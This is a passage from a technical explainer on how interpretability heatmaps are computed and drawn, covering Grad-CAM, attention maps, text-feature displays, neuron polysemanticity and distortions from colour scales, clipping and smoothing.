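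In a convolutional network, an activation map usually shows one channel, which is the grid of outputs from a single set of sliding weights. The value at each position depends on a limited region of the photograph called its receptive field. If the first layer's weights cover 3 × 3 pixels, its receptive fields are 3 pixels wide. Each further layer adds

(k − 1) × j

pixels to the width, where k is the width of that layer's weights and j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. Suppose three layers all have weights of width 3 and move two positions at a time. Then j is 2 for the second layer and 4 for the third, and the receptive field grows from 3 pixels to 7 and then 15.

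In the original design of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, the same sum comes to 483 pixels at the last convolutional layer. Its input photographs are usually 224 pixels wide, so even a position in the corner of the grid can depend on nearly the whole photograph.

The pixels in a receptive field don't all count equally. In one dimension, two layers of width 3 give a receptive field of five pixels, which connect to the final unit by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in roughly a bell curve, and that a fraction of the field accounts for most of it. The pixels under a bright cell are therefore a sensible first guess at what caused the activation. A researcher can check this guess by covering the rest of the photograph and seeing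 whether the activation persists.

### The Grad-CAM formula

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, combines all the channels of one layer into a map for one class. People usually apply it to the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 × 7. Write hₖ(p) for the activation of channel k at position p, and S for the raw score of the class. The method has six steps:

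1. Run the network on the photograph and keep the activations hₖ(p).
2. Run backward from S to the chosen layer, which gives the gradient ∂S/∂hₖ(p) for every channel and position.
3. Average each channel's 49 gradients to get one weight for the channel: αₖ = (1/49) × Σₚ ∂S/∂hₖ(p).
4. At each position, multiply every channel's activation by its weight and add up the products: M(p) = Σₖ αₖhₖ(p).
5. Replace negative totals with zero.
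6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and colour it.

Suppose there are two channels, one that responds to fur, with a weight of 0.5, and one that responds to printed paper, with a weight of −1. Where their activations are 6 and 2, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the position is bright. Where they are 3 and 2, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which the fifth step sets to zero. That position then looks the same as one with neither fur nor paper, although the fur channel was active there. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step because they wanted the map to show only evidence in favour of the class. Bau gives the formula without it, and a map drawn that way would keep the −0.5.

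A bright region in a Grad-CAM map means that channels that tend to raise the class score were active there. Bau points out that the map is fuzzy because it assigns credit to internal features, each summarising a region of the image, rather than to individual pixels.

### Forty-nine values behind a smooth patch

A 7 × 7 grid has 49 values, while a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, or 1,024 for every value. To stretch the grid over the photograph, the program uses interpolation, filling the gaps with blends of the nearest computed values.

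The outline of a patch depends on how the program blends. Suppose two neighbouring cells have values of 0.5 and 1.0, their centres are 32 pixels apart, and the colours start to look hot at 0.6. With linear blending, the value reaches 0.6 after

(0.6 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.5) × 32 = 6.4 pixels

measured from the weaker centre. If the program paints plain squares instead, the hot region starts at 16 pixels, where the two squares meet. The network computed nothing at either place. An outline that passes neatly between a dog's ear and the fence behind it could therefore move by ten pixels if someone changed a single setting in the plotting software.

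Interpolation also limits where the brightest point can be. Linear interpolation never produces a value above the computed values around it, so the peak falls at the centre of one of the 49 squares or, in the outermost squares, somewhere between the centre and the border. A peak on the dog's left eye may mean only that the eye lies near the centre of a square. Smoother interpolation, such as bicubic, can overshoot and give the peak a value the network never produced. Printing the map as 49 flat squares makes its floor, in Kulvicki's sense, easy to see.

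### Does averaging the gradients highlight unused places?

The third step of Grad-CAM discards information, because a channel may help the class at one position and do nothing for it at another. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places that the network did not use. A case with one channel and two positions is enough to show the problem. Suppose the score is six times the activation on the left and takes no account of the right:

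| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient of the score | 6 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 3 | 3 | 15 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 |

Grad-CAM makes the right side five times as strong as the left, though the score would be the same whatever happened there. HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

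H(p) = Σₖ hₖ(p) × ∂S/∂hₖ(p)

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only positions the network used if a single layer of weighted sums connects the last convolutional layer to the class scores. The map's values then add up to the class score, apart from a constant. In their experiments on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and smoother regions than HiResCAM did.

The criticism doesn't affect ResNet-50 and many other modern classifiers, which average each channel over all positions before they compute the scores. If channel k has a weight of wₖ in the class score, its gradient is wₖ/49 at every position, so averaging the gradients changes nothing and the two methods give the same map (before Grad-CAM removes the negative values). The difference matters for networks that give each position its own weights, such as the older VGG-16. VGG-16 also has several layers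 after the convolutions, with non-linear steps between them, so the proof doesn't cover it and HiResCAM's values are only a local approximation.

Bau writes that the averaging in Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification and that people use it because it works well in practice, as several applications and studies with human readers suggest. That is a fair reason to use Grad-CAM for finding objects, but a weaker reason to trust that the map shows what the network used. Readers may like a larger, smoother patch that covers the whole dog even when the score depended on the muzzle alone.

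HiResCAM's guarantee also applies only to the layer where the program computes the map. The map shows which of the 49 positions contributed to the score, but the activation at each position can still depend on pixels far outside its square.

### Checkerboards, bright borders and patch grids

Some regular patterns in heatmaps come from the arithmetic of the layers. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace one such pattern to uneven overlap. Suppose a layer moves a 3×3 window of weights across the image two pixels at a time. Along a row, pixels alternate between falling inside two windows and falling inside one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a pixel may fall inside four windows, two or one. On the backward pass, each window sends gradient to every pixel inside it. If all the weights and incoming gradients were 1, the gradient map would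 be a checkerboard of fours, twos and ones, whatever the photograph showed.

If the filters are 4 pixels wide and the step is still two, every pixel away from the border falls inside two windows in each direction, and the pattern disappears. ResNet-50's first layer has filters 7 pixels wide and a step of two, so its pixels fall inside three or four windows in each direction.

A checkerboard of this kind accurately shows the gradients, since the score is more sensitive to pixels that enter the sum more often. But the pattern comes from the network's layout rather than its response to the dog. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel helps to separate the two, because marks caused by the dog should move with it while the checkerboard stays in place.

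A bright frame around an activation map can be a response to padding, the zeros that convolutional layers usually add around the image so that the weights have something to multiply at the border. For example, an edge detector might have a weight of 8 in the middle and −1 in the eight cells around it. On a blank image in which every pixel is 1, the result in the interior is 8 − 8 = 0. Along a side, three of the neighbours are padding, so the result is 8 − 5 = 3. In a corner, five are padding, so it is 8 − 3 = 5. The activation map of the blank image therefore has a bright border with brighter corners.

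Vision transformers produce a different grid. A typical one divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. A map with one value per token has 14 × 14 = 196 values. Without interpolation, it looks like tiles whose edges follow the patch boundaries, not anything in the scene. Gradient maps of these networks can have up to 50,176 separate values, one per pixel, but they may still show a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels because the first layer applies the same weights to every patch.

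### Attention maps and bright spots in the background

An attention map shows weights computed by a transformer layer. For each token, the layer computes one weight for every token in the image. These weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to form a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Published maps often show the weights for an extra token that collects information about the whole image.

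A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the sum, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 4 adds 0.4. The map would show the first as six times brighter. A token in a late layer may also carry little information about its own patch, because every attention layer, including the first, lets it take in information from anywhere in the image, without convolution's preference for nearby pixels.

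In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that attention maps of several large vision transformers had scattered bright spots in plain areas such as sky or a blank wall. The spots came from about 2% of the tokens, whose norm (vector length) was around ten times that of the others. These tokens appeared mostly where a patch closely resembled its neighbours.

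To test what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. Classifiers given a high-norm token were worse than those given an ordinary one at predicting the token's position and the pixels of its patch, but much better at predicting the class of object in the image. The paper concludes that the network discards redundant information about a dull patch and reuses its token to hold information about the whole image. A bright spot on the sky therefore reflects the attention weights accurately, and the network may well rely on that token. This does not mean that the network relied on the sky, because the token can hold information about the whole image instead of the patch it started from.

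The remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training and discard them at the end. The model then used the registers for storage instead of the patches, the high-norm patches disappeared, and the attention maps became much cleaner.

Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, so later work tried to repair existing ones. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a small set of neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the bright spots to other places in the image, which is strong causal evidence that a spot's location need not depend on what the patch shows. They could also move the activity into one extra, untrained token, which cleaned up the maps about as well as trained registers without retraining. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision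 Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, instead added registers to a copy of a trained network and trained the copy to reproduce a cleaned-up version of the original's output.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues that the cause lies in training. The network learns to use background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image, according to the paper, because attention can reach every patch and the training signal describes only the image as a whole. If that is right, a map without bright dots may still give the background too much weight, since registers provide a different place to store information but don't change the conditions that lead to this shortcut.

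### Heatmaps over text

Researchers also draw activation heatmaps over text. A language model splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program shades each token by how strongly a single neuron or learned feature responded there. In models that generate text, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Many of these heatmaps show features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers turned to such features partly because single neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). These features can also be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God"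 might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

One reason for such surprises is the choice of passages. A typical display shows only the few passages with the highest activation from a large body of text run through the model. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such displays, describes the sample behind one feature as 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A reader who sees only the top 20 passages misses more than 99.9% of that sample, including all the weak and moderate responses.

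Scaling can make weak responses look strong. Suppose a neuron's activations on three words are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 in one passage and 2, 8 and 4 in another. If the program divides each passage by its own maximum, the two passages are shaded identically. If it divides both by the neuron's overall maximum of 8, the first passage is almost blank, with a peak at 5% of full colour.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences from each of several datasets that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a clear theme, but its top sentences from another dataset had a different one. Someone who had seen only one set would have been confident in a wrong interpretation of the neuron.

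Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 6 on song titles and 5 on names of chemicals. The top passages will all be song titles in a collection of music reviews and all names of chemicals in a chemistry textbook. In a mixture of the two, song titles may still fill the top 20. The shading is accurate each time, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the neuron responds only to the kind of text in the top passages.

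### Do neurons have one meaning after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, arguing that researchers had misread the classic examples. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 article that made the circuits around such neurons famous, now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

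Cammarata's preliminary figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B and count "poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how far one goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks less specific in a display that includes pale shading for weak activations.

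A neuron can also seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things because of how researchers examine it. *I Can See Everything*, a thezvi blog post, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses contained words beginning with "pr". In another case, some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it covered only the preceding text.

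Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The objection has some merit, since a patient observer can find something in common among almost any set of images. A proposed meaning is more convincing if it also predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs, including ones it should not respond to, such as the snail's shell.

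The size of the change since 2023 is also uncertain. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi rejects comparing that figure with 90% because the two come from different models and measures. In a closer comparison reported by Hindustan Times, Cammarata judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the earlier project, have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main doubt is what counts as "one meaning".

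A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers evidence that relies less on such judgements. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they examined in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, but the descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

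They also tested how much weak activations matter. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly supports showing top examples, because the model depends most on the strongest activations. But an average over ordinary text could hide weak activations that matter a lot in a few places. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) ties concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation and finds that changing only one range disturbs other concepts less than switching off the whole neuron. Pale and dark shading from the same neuron may therefore need different labels.

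None of this removes the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported, since a description can only be as broad as the text it is based on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about the studies from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work. It proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn within the prompt, and on text designed to defeat the model's safeguards.

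Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, which weakens one argument for using autoencoders. A neuron heatmap also has the advantage of showing values directly from the model, without a second network that might introduce errors.

### Reading positive and negative activations separately

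A text heatmap shows where a neuron is active but not what the activity does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined both. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The passages seem unrelated on a heatmap, but in both the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automated description based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

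That neuron does this work through negative activations. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation a times a fixed vector w to the model's running state:

contribution = a × w

An activation of −3 therefore adds −3w, which is equal in size and opposite in direction to what +3 adds. In the Llama neuron, −w promotes "John".

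In many current language models the activation is itself a product of two numbers, called here the gate and the input:

a = swish(gate) × input, where swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The swish function leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the neuron is strongly active only when the gate is positive, or "open". The input then decides the sign:

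| Gate | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

Shone and Dunlap report that the "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. With the numbers in the table, such a neuron's activations would be −7.86, −0.14 and 0.14. A display that ranks passages from highest to lowest activation would pick the ones with 0.14 and, if it scaled them by their maximum, show them in full colour. The passages with −7.86, where the neuron has most of its effect, would never appear.

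Dropping the signs creates a different problem, because passages with 7.86 and −7.86 would share one colour and one list of top examples. A neuron with a clear job at each end would then look like it had two unrelated jobs. For this reason, Cammarata's figure of 90% applies to poles, not to whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still differ.

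A text heatmap of such a neuron therefore needs two colours that meet at zero, and two sets of top passages, one from each end. Each end also needs its own label, because the negative end of a "Titanic" neuron need not represent an opposite concept.

In image networks that use ReLU, such as InceptionV1, negative activations are harder to see because ReLU sets them to zero. IBTimes UK reports that rounded shapes push the V-shape neuron in the negative direction, but an ordinary activation map is equally blank over a snail's shell and an empty wall. A map of the values before ReLU would show the difference, although the next layer receives zero in both cases.

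## How colour scales, clipping and smoothing change what is seen

After computing a map's numbers, a program turns them into a picture. It merges the colour channels, often drops the signs, cuts off extreme values, rescales the rest, sometimes blurs them, assigns colours and lays the result over the photograph. Most of these steps don't involve the network, yet each removes information or adds visible features. Default settings differ between tools, so the same numbers can produce very different pictures.

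### Dropping signs and merging colour channels

A gradient map of a colour photograph has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, but a heatmap shows only one. Suppose the three values are 3, −3 and 0. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods, adds them and by default takes the absolute value of the sum, which gives 0. The greyscale display in the *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a Google research group, adds the absolute values, which gives 6. Julia-XAI, a set of tools for the Julia programming language, also adds the channels by default, but users can instead choose the largest absolute value, here 3, as Simonyan and colleagues did.

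The same pixel is therefore blank in one picture and may be among the brightest in another, and both pictures are defensible. Making the pixel slightly lighter raises all three channels equally and leaves the score unchanged, as the 0 indicates. The score changes if the pixel becomes slightly redder and less green, but a display that adds the channels first does not show this.

In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn that the maps of two very different networks can look alike if they don't distinguish positive from negative values. But they found that negative values often lie right next to positive ones, across an edge in the photograph, where showing both mostly adds clutter. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative values only if they prove redundant.

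### Clipping the largest values

Suppose a row of five positions has the values −0.6, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 2.0. A program drops the signs and divides every value by the largest. Before dividing, it may clip the values, which means replacing any value above a limit with the limit.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | −0.6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Without clipping | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1 |
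| Clipped at 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Without clipping, the 2.0 takes up nearly the whole scale, and the three smallest values are so faint that most people would see them as blank. Clipping makes them visible but gives positions 1, 4 and 5 the same colour, although the value at position 5 is 20 times that at position 4. In a full-sized map, clipping also creates a patch of uniform colour whose edge marks only where the values pass the limit.

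Real maps often have a few very large values and many small ones. Sundararajan and colleagues found that an unclipped map of a fireboat showed little more than the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, covering 80% of the total took about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels. The largest value in the fireboat map was about 25 times that of the faintest pixel needed to cover 75% of the total. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, that pixel would be at about 10, which looks black. Clipping the top 1% of pixels raised it to about 50.

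Tools set the limit differently. By default, Captum clips the largest values that together make up 2% of the total attribution. In the five-value row, the 2.0 alone makes up 72% of the total, so this default clips nothing. PAIR sets the limit at a percentile of the pixels, and the 50th percentile of the row is 0.1. A Captum user would need to raise the setting from 2% to about 94% to get the same limit. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* also describes a lower limit, which blanks out weak values to filter out noise.

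Readers don't always prefer clipped heatmaps. Sundararajan and colleagues showed five eye doctors clipped and unclipped displays of the same attributions for 87 retinal images, with two doctors judging each image. The doctors preferred the unclipped display about two to one. They found that the unclipped display missed important features more often, but that the clipped one highlighted more irrelevant features. The clipping flattened the top 5% of values and set the bottom 30% to zero, which the researchers concluded was probably too aggressive.

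The experiment measured preference, not diagnostic accuracy, and "irrelevant" meant irrelevant to a doctor. In one image, the clipped map highlighted a notch that isn't a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that certain kinds of case may have been photographed more often with some makes of camera, so the network learned to use the notch. That highlight is useful to someone checking the network for shortcuts, even though it doesn't help a doctor make a diagnosis.

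### Scaling each map to its own maximum

Dividing each map by its own maximum hides differences in strength, as it did for the two text passages earlier. If every value in the five-value row were ten times smaller, its maximum would be 0.2, but the scaled map would look identical. A scaled map's apparent overall strength therefore fails the causal condition for a content-bearing feature, because all the values can change without changing the colours.

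Captum scales each map separately and warns the user only if the number it divides by is below 0.00001. Its colour bar is off by default and shows the values after scaling, so turning it on doesn't reveal the original values. Julia-XAI also scales each image separately but can apply one scale to a whole batch. Separate scaling can happen even if nobody chooses it, because the common plotting library Matplotlib by default spreads the colours over the full range of the data it receives, according to Seldon's documentation for its Alibi library.

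On a common scale, one image with extreme values can leave all the others blank. Scaling each map to its own maximum avoids this and is better for comparing positions within an image, but a common scale is better for comparing images.

Some programs, such as the satellite-image toolkit AiTLAS, also subtract the smallest value before dividing. Values of 5.0, 5.05 and 5.1 then become 0, 0.5 and 1, as do values of 0, 50 and 100, so a nearly flat map gets the same vivid peak as a steep one.

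In a signed map, this subtraction also moves the zero point. The default colours in Zennit's *Visualizing Results* run from blue at 0 through white at 0.5 to red at 1. If a program rescales the five-value row so that −0.6 becomes 0 and 2.0 becomes 1, white represents an original value of 0.7 instead of 0. The positive values 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 therefore appear blue, as if they counted against the class. Scaling by the largest absolute value keeps zero at white, and both Zennit and Julia-XAI offer this option.

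In an older version of MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, the default scaling turned the smallest value into 1 and the largest into 0. With a colour map that runs from blue to red, the strongest position would be blue, and a reader who assumed that red meant strong would mistake the weakest positions for the strongest.

### Smoothing a finished map

TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes a display that by default keeps only positive values and blurs them with a radius of 5, to draw attention to regions instead of single pixels. Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. For example, the scaled row 0.3, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 1 can be blurred by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, counting anything beyond the ends as zero. Position 4 then rises from 0.05 to 0.28, almost entirely because of the 1 next to it, while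 position 1 falls from 0.3 to 0.15. As a result, position 1 goes from six times as strong as position 4 to about half as strong.

Blurring spreads a strong value into a soft halo, so its exact location is lost. The halo can look much like the rounded patches that come from enlarging a coarse grid.

pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction* offers two optional kinds of smoothing for "nice looking" maps that fit objects better. One combines the maps from six versions of the photograph, some of them mirrored or with the brightness changed by 10%. The other keeps only the main pattern shared by the weighted activation channels. The six-version method runs the network again each time, so its result still depends on the network, as SmoothGrad's does. But, as with Grad-CAM's larger patches, a better fit to the object isn't evidence of a more accurate map.

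Sundararajan and colleagues use standard image-processing operations to fill small holes in a map and remove stray specks. They acknowledge that this could misrepresent a network that relies on a noise-like texture, and suggest giving users a separate control for this step.

### False boundaries in rainbow colour maps

Many heatmaps use a rainbow colour map called jet, which runs from dark blue through cyan, yellow and red to dark red. It is the default in AiTLAS, in the TorchCAM library documented by Fernandez in *Source code for torchcam.utils*, and in Overcomplete, a toolkit from the Kempner Institute for displaying learned features.

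The trouble with jet is that its colours don't get steadily lighter or darker. Vision scientists have had people compare the brightness of lights of different colours, and found that green light looks much brighter than blue light of the same power. On a standard screen, green accounts for about 72% of the luminance of white, red for 21% and blue for 7%. These weights give jet approximately the following luminance:

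| Value on the scale | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | dark blue | medium blue | light green | orange | dark red |
| Luminance, relative to white | 2% | 23% | 77% | 43% | 5% |

The scale's luminance peaks near yellow and then falls, so the strongest positions are almost as dark as the weakest. In a greyscale printout, the centre of a hot patch looks like a hole with a bright ring around it. The ring can also mislead in colour, because people see fine detail and shape mainly through differences in luminance rather than hue.

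The jet colour scale shows bands even when a map's values rise evenly from left to right. People tend to sort hues into categories such as green and yellow, so a step from one category to the next looks larger than an equal step within one. The slope of jet's luminance also changes abruptly around cyan and yellow. People see light and dark stripes where a smooth gradient suddenly becomes steeper or flatter, an effect the physicist Ernst Mach described in the 1860s. A reader may take the edges of these bands for boundaries between regions that the network treated differently, although the values contain no such boundaries.

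A colour map that steadily darkens or brightens avoids most of this. Captum's default for unsigned maps, for example, runs from white to dark blue. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that perceived brightness doesn't increase in proportion to the value, so a value twice as large may not look twice as bright. Abrupt changes of hue can be useful when they mark a meaningful boundary, as in Kulvicki's grid of safe and dangerous temperatures.

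Colours also mean different things in different tools, so someone used to reading one map can easily misread another. In Captum's signed maps, red marks negative values and green marks positive ones, whereas red usually means positive in blue-and-red maps. By default, Google Cloud uses green and pink for integrated gradients but a blue-to-yellow scale for XRAI, another method.

### Colour maps for readers with impaired vision

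Many colour-blind people struggle to tell red from green, and designers have developed colour maps whose colours they can distinguish more easily. *See What I Mean?* tested one of these, Cividis, alongside two common blue-and-red colour maps, BWR and Coolwarm. In March 2025, the study recruited 455 people through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one of three attribution methods, in all three colour maps. They judged whether the AI's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work.

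Accuracy averaged 51.4%, about the same as guessing, and didn't differ significantly between people with and without impairments. But those with impairments were less confident, reported more effort and felt less efficient. The effect sizes were about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. For efficiency, the gap was 0.25 with BWR, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm. The paper concludes that the accessible colour map did not narrow the gap and may have widened it.

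The evidence for a wider gap is weak. The tests compare people with and without impairments within each colour map, but don't compare the colour maps with each other. Some of the reported p-values also don't match the stated group sizes. With 377 and 78 people, the gap of 0.46 in confidence under Cividis would have a p-value far below the reported 0.0016. The Cividis and Coolwarm results therefore probably come from fewer people, and the differences between colour maps may be due to chance. The study also doesn't rule out an effect of colour maps on accuracy, since a better colour map could hardly have helped if the task was too hard for almost everyone.

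### Edges that come from the photograph

Blending a heat layer with a photograph changes the layer's colours, as the earlier example of white fur and a black nose showed, and adds the photograph's edges. If the heat layer has the same value over a dog's white ear and the black background behind it, the blended picture still has a sharp edge around the ear. A reader may mistake this edge for the border of a region that the network picked out.

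The photograph's edges show through more strongly when the heat layer is less opaque. Overcomplete's default opacity is 0.35, according to the Kempner Institute, so the photograph makes up 65% of the blend. At that setting, a black-to-white edge in the photograph produces a brightness step of 166 out of 255, while an edge in the heat layer can produce a step of at most 89. Captum's default opacity is 0.5, which gives the two layers equal weight. Captum also turns the photograph grey first, so viewers can't mistake its hues for heat colours, but its edges remain.

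*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2017) uses another kind of display, in which the map acts as a window onto the photograph. Captum has a similar option, which multiplies each pixel of the photograph by the scaled value of the map. A pixel with a brightness of 200 and a map value of 0.1 then appears at a brightness of 20, the same as a pixel with a brightness of 20 and a map value of 1. Black pixels stay black whatever their map value, and any fine detail in the display may come from the photograph alone.

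Printing the photograph beside a bare heatmap avoids these problems, but makes it harder to match positions. As a compromise, Sundararajan and colleagues draw outlines. They turn the map into a mask of zero and non-zero pixels, group the connected non-zero pixels, and draw only the borders of the groups with the most attribution. On 51 retinal images, doctors preferred these outlines to the clipped heatmaps by about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 judgements that went against the outlines, the doctor cited a missing feature. The experiment didn't compare outlines with unclipped maps, which the doctors had also preferred to clipped ones.

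A programmer can find out what a display adds to the data by giving it numbers with a known pattern. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) tested *GeoXplain*, a tool for explaining weather models, by using it to draw even ramps, soft blobs, checkerboards and single spikes, then comparing screenshots with independently drawn references. If an even ramp appears with bands, the bands come from the display. A single spike shows how far smoothing spreads a value.

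### How much detail should a heatmap show?

Contours and masks leave out most of a map's values. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether this matters to readers, using Grad-CAM maps of everyday objects. They divided 90 people, about half of them college students, into three groups of 30. One group saw masks, which show only whether each value is above a limit. Another saw contours, lines that join positions of equal value, at five levels. The third saw full heatmaps.

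In each of 60 trials, each person saw nine versions of one map, drawn with different limits, and selected all those they thought captured the object faithfully. Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted their objects imperfectly, because nearly any display would be adequate for an obvious match or mismatch. They measured fit as the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover.

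When the fit was poor, the type of display made little difference. As the fit improved, people accepted more versions, especially with the detailed displays. Each 0.1 improvement in fit went with about 0.85 more accepted versions for contours, 0.80 for heatmaps and 0.44 for masks. In one example, a map of a polar bear had two bright regions with a darker gap at the bear's waist. A participant who saw heatmaps accepted six versions, while one who saw masks accepted three. Zhao and colleagues think the heatmap reader could allow for the gap and ignore fainter areas around the bear, while the mask split the bear in two.

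This is good evidence that people use the extra detail, but not that it leads them to better conclusions. The participants judged how well a map fitted an object, not whether the network relied on that object. The numbers of accepted versions also aren't strictly comparable, because the nine masks differed in only one limit, while the heatmaps differed in both the lowest and highest values on the colour scale.

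People also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (on average 3.6 of the nine) than of maps that covered too little (2.4). The difference was especially clear for contours and heatmaps. For maps that covered too much, people favoured versions with the lower limit set higher, which hides the weaker values outside the object. A designer can therefore make a map seem to fit an object better without changing its values.

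A mask hides how close the discarded values were to the limit, which is a strong reason to prefer a richer display such as a heatmap. If the limit is 0.5, a position with a value of 0.49 looks the same in the mask as one with a value of 0. A heatmap can also show weak responses in places where nobody thought to look.

However, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in judgements between heatmaps and contours with only five levels, so much of the fine gradation in a heatmap may be unnecessary for this kind of task. Participants found contours more mentally demanding, with an average rating of 5.6 against 5.0 for heatmaps, but contours leave more of the photograph visible. Koprolin and colleagues offer contours because an analyst can draw them over a coloured map of temperature or humidity without two colour scales competing.

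A coarse display can still suit an equally coarse claim, as in Kulvicki's proposal for brain images, but its limit needs to be stated and preferably adjustable. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a slider for clipping. A similar slider for a mask's limit would show whether the gap at the bear's waist closes after a tiny change or only after a large one.

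## Tests on models: which visible features depend on what the model learned

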